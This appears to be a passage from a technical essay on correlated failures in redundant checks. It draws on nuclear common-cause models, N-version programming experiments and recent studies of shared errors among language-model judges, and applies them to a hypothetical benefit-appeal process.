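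The way a checklist combines its scores also affects β. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) compares two older schemes. The first multiplies 19 scores between zero and one, where a low score means a good defence. If 18 defences are almost worthless, at 0.99 each, and the last scores 0.1, β is only 0.083, so one good defence can hide many bad ones. The second scheme grades eight factors from A (poor) to E (ideal), adds the points for each grade and divides by 51,000, which keeps β between 0.001 and 0.3. A single bad factor can dominate this total. A system with a C for everything gets a β of about 0.017, which rises to about 0.05 if its grade for redundancy and diversity drops to A. The second scheme seems safer for institutions, because a strong complaints procedure does little to make up for several bodies using the same faulty source.

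### What the models assume

O'Connor and Mosleh include symmetry among the assumptions of ratio models. In Rausand's account, symmetry means that all components have the same failure rate, that every combination of a given size is equally likely to fail, and that removing some components does not affect the rest. Identical pumps come close to meeting these conditions, but a tribunal and a newspaper do not, since they probably miss different shares of errors. Removing one body could also affect the others. If a tribunal closed, for example, the ombudsman would probably receive more complaints and might have less time for each.

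The models also assume that the ratio is stable enough to carry over from one setting to another. This assumption can fail, as in the training example at the start, where each check missed 10% of errors with a β of 0.2 and training then reduced its misses to 5% without changing the shared cause. An analyst who kept the old β would predict that about 1.2% of errors get past both checks, when the true figure is 2.1%.

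The ratio also varies between types of equipment. Ma and colleagues report that the prior estimates of the alpha factors are 40–70% lower than the generic ones for pumps and generators, 20–100% higher for valves, and two to three times higher for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water. The next NRC update will use separate priors for each type of component. Since the ratio differs this much between components of the same plant, there is no reason to expect one estimated for pumps to apply to a pair of language models.

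Using a generic ratio also means assuming that every cause of failure can spread through the group. The ratio averages over all the causes in the database, including some that could not affect the components being analyzed. For example, if two pumps have different installation procedures, the ratio still includes failures that spread through a shared procedure, so the owner gets no credit for having removed that link.

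### Separating the causes

Causal alpha factors address this last assumption. Nuclear companies had objected to the way the NRC judged the seriousness of particular failures. If dirty water stopped one pump, they argued, it made no sense to assess the danger to the others with a ratio that also reflected design mistakes and human error. The new method calculates a separate factor for each cause:

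α(k, i) = n(k, i) / n(i)

Here n(i) is the number of failure events from cause i, and n(k, i) is the number of those in which exactly k components failed. Averaging the factors, each weighted by its cause's share of all events, gives the ordinary alpha factor. Suppose the environment caused 20 of the 100 events in the earlier example, including two of the three triple failures. The triple-failure factor is then 0.10 for environmental causes and 0.0125 for the rest, and the weighted average is still 0.03. An analyst who knows that the cause was environmental should use 0.10, which is more than three times the average.

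Ma and colleagues divide the causes into five groups: faults internal to the component, design (including construction and manufacturing), environment, human action and "other". In their 2026 comparison of starting estimates, the design factors are about 40–80% higher than the generic average and the environmental factors are two to three times higher. Human factors are up to 25% lower, and internal-fault factors are about 50% lower. This pattern makes sense, since a design error is present in every copy and dirty water reaches every pump on the same intake, while parts tend to wear out at different times. But it doesn't hold in every case. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the generic α₂ is 0.0107, and the human factor (0.0194) is higher than the design factor (0.0152). The environmental factor is the highest, at 0.0347.

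In the benefit case, the shared model corresponds to design and the shared case file corresponds to environment, so the finding gives some reason to examine the model and the case file before the habits of individual reviewers. It is not evidence of how large the ratios would be for AI.

Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, question how reliable the causal figures are even for reactors. The database allows only one cause for each failure, and many failures have several. In one example, maintenance workers leave a pump's control cabinet badly sealed, a steam leak later fills the room with moisture, and the pump stops. The database would probably record humidity, an environmental cause, although better maintenance might have prevented the failure. The coding is also inconsistent. One joint failure is coded as a manufacturing error, but the record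 for one of its three components lists wear as the cause. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, so high that Wishart and colleagues would treat them as undetermined.

They also argue that some environmental failures do not belong in these models. For extreme environmental stress, such as debris that blocks a plant's water intake, α₂ is 0.219, more than ten times the generic starting value of 0.0205. But these failures follow from an identifiable event rather than occurring at random, so Wishart and colleagues would put the event itself in the plant model, as analysts do with fires and floods. Part of the high environmental average may therefore come from links that should have been modeled explicitly. The scanning fault in the benefit case is also a link that should be modeled explicitly.

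Ma and colleagues accept that the causal categories often fit poorly with the deficiencies the NRC has to judge, and that the figures mix different components and types of failure. For now, they prefer factors specific to each component type.

### Overlapping groups and software

Components can also share some features and not others. O'Connor and Mosleh's partial alpha factor model gives each coupling factor its own ratio and includes only those that a pair of components has in common. In their worked example, which uses assumed data, pumps 1 and 2 have the same maintenance team and location, while pumps 1 and 3 have only an installation procedure in common. If maintenance accounts for 35% of failures, of which 3% spread, and the environment for 50%, of which 5.69% spread, the assessed α₂ for pumps 1 and 2 is

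0.35 × 0.03 + 0.50 × 0.0569 ≈ 0.039

For pumps 1 and 3, it is 0.15 × 0.007, or about 0.001. The ordinary model would use 0.04 for both pairs. In the refined model, giving pumps 1 and 2 different installation procedures had almost no effect, while keeping pump 3 in another room with another maintenance team removed nearly all of its common-cause risk.

Software rarely comes with the records this calculation needs. Shorthill and colleagues therefore use a modified beta factor that Kančev and Čepin proposed in 2012. Each component can belong to several groups, and each group has its own β. Suppose three controllers, A, B and C, use the same procedures, and A and B also share a location. The procedures define a group of three and the location a group of two. With illustrative βs of 0.30 and 0.10 and a Q of 0.01, all three fail together because of the procedures with probability 0.003, and A and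 B fail together because of the location with probability 0.001. A's independent failures make up the remaining 0.006. In total, A and B fail together on about 4 demands in 1,000 and A and C on about 3, whereas the ordinary beta factor would treat the two pairs alike.

The method requires identical components with the same Q. It can also give impossible results, because the betas can add up to more than 1. If they were 0.9 and 0.3, a component's common-cause failures would exceed its total failures. Kančev and Čepin suggest scaling the betas down in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25, though this leaves no independent failures.

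To choose the betas, Shorthill and colleagues adapt the additive checklist with its eight grades. They raise the upper limit from 0.3 to 0.999, because identical copies of a program contain identical defects and can be expected to fail together most of the time. They give more weight to software diversity and human interaction, and they replace physical separation with the similarity of the inputs, because moving a copy to another building does not remove its defects. Different inputs can help because a defect causes a failure only under particular conditions, which the copies may not all meet at once.

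For two institutions with the same AI model, the questions in this version are more useful than those in the hardware checklist, which cannot produce a β above 10%. The institutions would need to know whether the two tools run the same model and receive the same files. The grades and weights would still be expert judgement, and a single β would apply to all inputs, easy or hard.

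## Why separately built systems fail on the same cases

Two doctors who trained in different countries and have never met may both miss the same rare disease. They share no equipment or procedures, but the disease is so hard to recognise that most doctors would miss it. A single beta factor cannot represent this kind of joint failure.

Software engineers encountered this problem when they tried to make programs reliable through redundancy. Copies of one program contain the same defects, so engineers turned to *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system outputs the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, conjectured that separately written programs would be unlikely to contain similar errors. Some engineers went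 further and assumed that the programs would fail independently.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out common faults.

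Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already run on several million test cases, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of operation.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, just under 1%. The average was about 700 failures per million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when independent programs would have been expected to do so less than once in the million tests. On two inputs, eight programs failed at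 once.

Knight and Leveson attributed some of the shared faults to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of the same inputs. Common teaching does not explain the shared failures, because programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, since an earlier project had used and corrected it.

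Other programs failed on the same cases because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

Redundancy still helped. Groups of three programs that voted by majority failed about 40 times per million on average, far less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once per million.

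### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. They argued that it had not tested N-version programming at all, since the method, as Avizienis describes it in *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), includes diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules that isolate the teams. They also thought that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

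In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their students had also worked in isolation, and that the students' programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They argued that counting identical faults was irrelevant because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and they found no sign that the six-language study had tested for independence. That study's 64-page specification prescribed much of the design, while their own six-page specification left the algorithms open.

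Joseph also objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of its programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce an answer has also failed. Joseph's objection would have some force for institutions, where a disagreement can prompt someone to look again. But if two checks both uphold a wrong refusal, they have given the same wrong answer, even if their reasons differ.

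Later evidence supports Knight and Leveson's rejection of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. A NASA-led team, which included Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected it. The size of the effect in other work is less certain, since these were small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and found 429 coincident failures, against an expected 115, though this may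 partly reflect training data shared by the AI models as well as the shared task.

### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why even perfectly separate development does not produce independent failures. They imagined the population of programs that developers might write for a task and defined θ(x) as the share that fail on input x. Later writers call θ the *difficulty function*.

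Now pick two programs separately at random and run both on x. Each fails with probability θ(x). Since nothing connects them, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, one program fails with probability E[θ] and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. High difficulty alone does not cause dependence. If programs failed on 82% of attempts at every input, their failures would still be independent.

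The same formula applies to checks if θ(x) is the chance that a check misses the error in case x. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of cases are easy, with θ = 0.02, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.82. Each check misses

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

or 10% of errors. Two checks both miss

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.0676

or 6.8%, compared with 1% under independence. The variance accounts for the other 5.8 percentage points.

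When one check misses an error, the case is more likely to be a hard one. Hard cases account for 82% of the errors that one check misses, so the chance that the other check misses the same error rises from 10% to about 68%. The same problem would affect a tribunal that hears only the refusals an internal review has upheld, however careful its judges are.

| Checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with easy and hard cases |
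|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.4% |

A beta factor of about 0.66 would also give 6.8% for two checks, so data on pairs alone cannot show whether a shared component or varying difficulty is responsible. The two explanations give different figures for larger groups. With that beta factor, 6.6% of errors would get past all four of four checks, and adding more checks would hardly lower the figure. With varying difficulty, the figure keeps falling, though slowly, because each new check has some chance of catching even a hard case.

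Majority voting does much worse on these numbers. Three checks that decide by majority get 9.3% of cases wrong and five get 9.6%, because most checks miss the error in a hard case, and a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee showed that there can be a best number of programs, beyond which adding more increases the failure rate. More programs help in an example with far easier inputs, where a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. But bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five it would take if they failed independently.

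These results are averages over the programs or checks that someone might have picked, and a particular pair can do better or worse. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one Irvine program failed 260 times but never together with any Virginia program. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that engineers have to measure the dependence between the versions they actually have. Littlewood and his colleagues also doubt that anyone could estimate θ for a new project, since that would take many separately written programs. Some indirect evidence that difficulty matters comes from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which found that failures of AI-written programs coincide more strongly on edge cases.

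### Using different methods on purpose

Difficulty depends on who is doing the task and how. Littlewood and Miller used this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to extend the model to teams that have to work differently, for example with different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method, A or B, has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

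The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. The illustrative table below pairs the check from the earlier example with possible second checks, each of which misses 10% of errors overall.

| Second check | Misses in easy cases | Misses in hard cases | Both checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | 2% | 82% | 6.8% |
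| Somewhat different | 5% | 55% | 4.6% |
| Equally good on all cases | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Strong where the first is weak | 11% | 1% | 0.3% |

Negative covariance is possible but hard to rely on. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call rather contrived. To plan for negative covariance, a manager would have to know which cases each method handles badly, and few do. A method with different weaknesses can also be a worse choice if it is poor overall. A second check that missed 75% of errors in easy and hard cases alike would have zero covariance with the first, yet the pair would let through 7.5% of errors, more than two checks using the better method would.

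Littlewood and Miller proved that when several methods are equally good and one success is enough, it is best to use all of them as evenly as possible. With four checks and two methods, that means two checks with each method. The rule does not hold for majority votes, where mixing methods can make the result worse.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended the argument from programs to the methods used to find faults in them, which are checks in the sense used here. Applying one method twice is less effective than independence would suggest, unless the method is equally likely to miss every fault. Two different methods can do better than independence would suggest if each tends to find the faults the other misses. They think such gains are more plausible for fault-finding than for writing programs,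 and easier to measure.

### A fact that is not in the file

Suppose a woman claims a benefit because she can no longer wash or dress without help. Her doctor's letter gives the diagnosis but does not mention that she needs help, and she left the question about it on the form blank out of embarrassment. The agency wrongly refuses the claim. The official, the tribunal's clerks, the ombudsman's staff and the reporters could all use different AI models on different hosts, or none at all, and most would still find that the refusal matched the papers.

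Rescanning the original would recover the page that the scanner dropped, but no technical change can recover a sentence that nobody wrote. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this problem in their scheme for grading auditors. Their formula gives zero correlation when two reviewers share no components, but they call this an assumption and accept that such reviewers still miss the same hard inputs. They add that no inventory of components records this kind of correlation, even between a human reviewer and an AI system.

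A different way of checking might help. Suppose the hard cases in the illustrative figures are those where the decisive fact is missing from the file. If all four bodies only read the papers, they all miss about one wrong refusal in 22. If the tribunal instead holds a hearing, asks the claimant about her day and misses 10% of errors in hard and easy cases alike, all four miss about one in 180. The tribunal's overall miss rate is the same in both arrangements.

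Hearings have hard cases too, such as claimants who play down their difficulties or cannot attend. Some of these people will also have left the decisive fact off the form, which would make the covariance positive again. If the woman is too embarrassed to answer the question in front of a judge, a phone call to her doctor might reveal more than a hearing.

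## How often different AI models make the same mistakes

In the benefit case, the tribunal could switch to another developer's AI model and change nothing else. This would help if omissions by model family A are unrelated to those of any other family, as the fault tree assumes. Researchers have tested that assumption by giving many models the same questions and comparing which ones they get wrong.

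### Measures of shared error

The most direct measure is *agreement when both are wrong*. Researchers take the questions that two models both got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. If a question has three wrong options, models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The measure does not show how often both models are wrong. It is also uninformative when a check can only uphold or overturn a decision, because two models that are both wrong about a case must then have given the same answer.

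*Correlation of error indicators* does work for such checks. Each model gets a 1 for every case it gets wrong and a 0 for every case it gets right, and ρ is the correlation between the two lists. If both models have the same error rate q, then

P(both wrong) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

ρ is 0 when models err independently and 1 when they always err together. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, where each check missed 10% of errors and both missed the same 6.8%, ρ is 0.64.

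*Chance-corrected agreement* rescales a measure of agreement so that 0 means no more than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and chance would give 33%, their agreement corrected for chance is 0.40. This figure depends heavily on how researchers define chance agreement.

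The *effective number of votes* is how many independent judges would carry the same information as a correlated panel. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging n independent votes divides their variance by n, but averaging votes with a correlation of ρ divides it only by n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). This formula comes from survey research, where a pollster learns less about a country from ten neighbours than from ten strangers. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent votes. With a ρ of 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent votes and a hundred judges to 2.5.

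### Hundreds of models on the same tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice tests.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
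| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The figure for random choice is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would produce. That level is easy to exceed, though, because test writers make some wrong options tempting, and two people who make the same arithmetic mistake will choose the same option.

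More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 13 to 14 points more often on HELM. Coming from the same company adds about 7 points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. One possible reason is that accurate models make few simple mistakes, so a larger share of their errors are on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. An agency and a tribunal that each buy the best model available may make more similar errors than if they had bought worse ones.

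Such comparisons can also reveal links that suppliers have not disclosed. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Two Meta models known to share a base agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The ombudsman in the benefit case, whose vendor will not name its model, could run a similar test.

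The task closest to casework in the same study was screening job applicants. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how much error the models share, because if the human rater misjudged a résumé, every model that rated it properly would appear to be wrong in the same direction.

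Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from anyone, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of that difference is harmless, since 20 careful recruiters would also agree that certain applicants did not suit the job. But an applicant whom the models underrate gains little from applying to more employers.

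Shared errors also distort audits. When one model graded the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A department that uses another model to test its summarising tool could overestimate the tool's accuracy for the same reason.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Developers now often use language models to grade the output of other models, and some have several models vote in the hope that their errors will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

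The nine judges were wrong on an average of 32.5% of the items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Together they were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been right on about 29 items, and there would probably have been no items that all nine got wrong.

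A majority vote of the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. On three other sets of questions, the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes and did worse than its best member. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

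Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appeared. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or one in eleven. If the judges had erred independently, about one in 5,000 of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Kohli tested whether varying difficulty explained the gap between the panel and independent judges by grouping the items by how much the annotators disagreed. This accounted for only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with finer groups. The result does not rule out a difficulty function of the kind Eckhardt and Lee described, because the sentences that are hard for language models may not be the ones that people disagree about. About half of the 51 items that every judge got wrong involved the same bias, in which the models reported a contradiction where most people did not.

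### The same counts in engineering terms

An analyst can treat each wrong answer as a component failure and each item with at least one wrong answer as a failure event. The following calculation uses Kohli's published counts but is not Kohli's own.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Items with at least one wrong judge | 1,000 − 290 | 710 |
| Share of those items on which all nine were wrong (α₉) | 51 / 710 | 7% |
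| Errors made by the average judge | 32.5% of 1,000 | 325 |
| Share of the average judge's errors that all nine made | 51 / 325 | 16% |

If only causes that defeat the whole group count, the beta factor is therefore about 0.16. Most shared errors involve only some of the judges. On the 710 items that at least one judge got wrong, an average of 4.1 judges were wrong, compared with about 3.0 if their errors had been independent. The beta-factor model thus describes such a panel badly. The published counts are not enough to calculate the other alpha factors.

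An institution that used only two of these judges should not rely on the 16% figure. With an error rate of 32.5% and a ρ of 0.39, a second judge would be wrong on about 59% of the items that the first got wrong.

The effective number of votes describes how precise an average vote is, not how often every judge fails. If nine judges behaved like 2.18 independent ones, all nine would be wrong on 0.325 to the power of 2.18, or 8.6% of items. All nine were actually wrong on 5.1%. Two panels with the same ρ can differ in how often every member fails.

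### Same family, different family

The nine-judge panel included two models from OpenAI and two from Meta. Within each pair, the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for models from different families. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel.

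*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, found a larger family effect. The researchers had models read 12,726 product descriptions and decide whether each one supported a stated fact, contradicted it or left it open. They took one model from each of seven families and gave each model three different sets of instructions, which made 21 configurations. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family, 0.34 across families and 0.36 overall. At that overall correlation, the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

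The configurations "within a family" were the same model with different instructions, so the correlation of 0.53 suggests how much an agency and a tribunal would gain by each writing their own instructions for the same model. The table below applies both correlations to two tools that each miss 10% of errors. It is illustrative, because correlations measured on product descriptions may not hold for benefit files.

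| Two tools that each miss 10% of errors | ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Models from different families | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Same model, different instructions | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Always miss the same errors | 1 | 10.0% |

Changing the model family helps, but it closes less than half of the gap between 5.8% and the 1.0% expected if the models failed independently. The fault tree for the benefit case should therefore include an event for omissions that several model families share, as well as M, the event for family A alone.

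Some of the product errors resemble the case of the doctor's letter that never mentioned the claimant's need for help. In one, a description of a wall clock did not indicate whether the clock had an alarm. The correct verdict was that the text left the question open, but the panel accepted the statement that there was no alarm. In 235 of its 630 errors, the panel similarly accepted a statement that the text did not support.

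Other panels give similar or higher correlations. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) had 13 models with publicly available weights score chatbot answers. They recorded whether each score was close enough to a reference score, and these results had an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 between models. At that level of correlation, three judges are worth about 1.5 independent votes.

### Newer models and a different kind of model

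The most recent comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), includes models that were current in September 2026. It compares three LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models" (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) on grading essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. A decision model writes no text and returns only a probability for each permitted answer, so one might expect it to make different mistakes from an LLM.

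The researchers took Jev's 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of material. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If their errors had been unrelated to Jev's, the figure would have been 50.3%, judging by how often each model gave the same wrong answer to comparable items. The language models repeated 86.5% of Decider's confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. The vendors' more expensive models repeated 94.8% of Jev's.

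These percentages cover only the most confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, repetition exceeded the expected rate by 9 to 34 percentage points, depending on the material. But confident errors matter most in an office that lets a cheap tool decide the clear cases and sends only the doubtful ones to a better tool, because nobody looks at the clear cases again. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this arrangement and found that it saved money but was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single model in the same price class, even with the most favourable cut-off for doubt.

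A model's internal design may matter less than its training data. The training code Perplexity released for Decider uses a GPT-5.6 model to label some examples, so Decider may have picked up some of that model's mistakes. TypeSafe does not disclose Jev's training data.

### Predicting which models will fail together

A buyer would ideally know which models make different mistakes before running any test cases. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from the way models write. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how different the answers were with a file compressor. A compressor saves space by finding patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text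 x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance is close to 0 if the second text adds almost nothing new and close to 1 if the texts have few patterns in common. Part of the distance only reflects which characters the models use. The researchers removed this part by repeating the measurement on scrambled copies of the texts, which left the part that depends on the order of the characters. They also measured how similar the answers were in meaning.

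The models then answered questions from ten unrelated benchmarks. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers, calculated for all 703 pairs of models, averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Similarity of meaning made no visible difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. With meaning and accuracy held fixed, the rank correlation between compression distance and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks.

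The method is interesting for an office whose supplier will not name its model, because it needs only the model's output. But it is not yet a good basis for choosing a model. A rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between pairs, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a panel of dissimilar models makes better decisions. The result also depends heavily on the correction for scrambled text. Without it, greater distance between models was associated with slightly more shared failure.

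The definition of chance also makes the models' errors look more independent than they are, because it accounts for how often the other 36 models converge on the same wrong answer to a question. If every model gives the same wrong answer, that agreement counts largely as chance, even though any check that used one of these models would miss the error.

### Panels whose misses overlap less

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, see more benefit in combining judges. They took 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems, replaced one step in each with a plausible step that did not follow, and asked three models whether the altered step followed from the previous ones. All three models caught the same 79.8% of the planted errors. GPT-4.1 missed 78, o4-mini 36 and DeepSeek-V3.1 24. Mittal and Arike describe the overlap between these misses as low and suggest that together the models could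 catch more than 98%.

The overlap in this panel is low, but still higher than it would be if the models made mistakes independently. By a calculation from the reported counts, GPT-4.1 missed 15 of the 24 errors that DeepSeek missed, when about four would be expected by chance. It also missed at least 23 of the 36 that o4-mini missed, when about six would be expected. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both come from OpenAI. The table compares this panel with the others.

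| Study | Task | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | Scoring chatbot answers | 0.45–0.53 | 1.5 from 3 judges |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 from 9 judges |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Facts in product descriptions | 0.36 | 2.6 from 21 configurations |
| Mittal and Arike (calculated from their counts) | Planted errors in mathematics | 0.30–0.37 | 1.7–1.9 from 3 judges |

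The papers' correlations differ less than their conclusions. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies judge panels by different standards. Kohli counts a panel as right if most of its members are right, whereas Mittal and Arike consider whether at least one judge notices the error. Kohli's panel also looks much better by the second standard. Its best judge was wrong on 28.2% of items, but all nine were wrong on only 5.1%.

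The second standard applies in the benefit case, because only one of the four bodies needs to catch the error. Its drawback is false alarms. DeepSeek caught the most planted errors, but it also objected to 29.6% of the correct steps. If one objection is enough to reopen a case, a panel raises at least as many false alarms as the member that raises the most.

The results also depend on how researchers obtain the errors and correct answers. Mittal and Arike had a language model write the false steps, many of which changed a number or symbol that a judge could check against the previous line. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to spot, and people cannot easily plant a kind of mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

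In the Amazon study, the panel scored 95.0%, against 92.1% for the best single configuration. But for 89% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label as correct because the panel's majority agreed with it, so the majority was right by definition on those products. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12, none of them among the 100 on which all 21 configurations had agreed. Unanimous agreement therefore seems to have been more reliable than on Kohli's panel, perhaps because a product description usually gives enough information to determine the label, while a pair of ambiguous sentences may not.

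### From test questions to case files

Some of the errors that models share may not be errors, because a model can be marked wrong for an answer that a large minority of people also chose. Of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the items on which the human annotators disagreed most. On 22 of them, no answer had the support of more than half of the annotators. Rao and Callison-Burch had several people's ratings for 72 of Jev's confident errors, and the raters disagreed on 62.

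Ambiguity does not explain everything. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, Kohli's nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Disputed cases also matter to institutions, because if four bodies consult models that all favour the same side of an arguable question, the claimant no longer hears from people who might have seen it differently.

People make correlated errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the questions, which implies a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16. This probably understates the correlation among human reviewers in an institution. The estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable strangers who share only the item they are judging, while officials in one agency share training, manuals and colleagues. It also counts the annotators' own majority answer as correct. Whether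 replacing human reviewers with several models makes a set of checks less independent depends on how alike the reviewers were.

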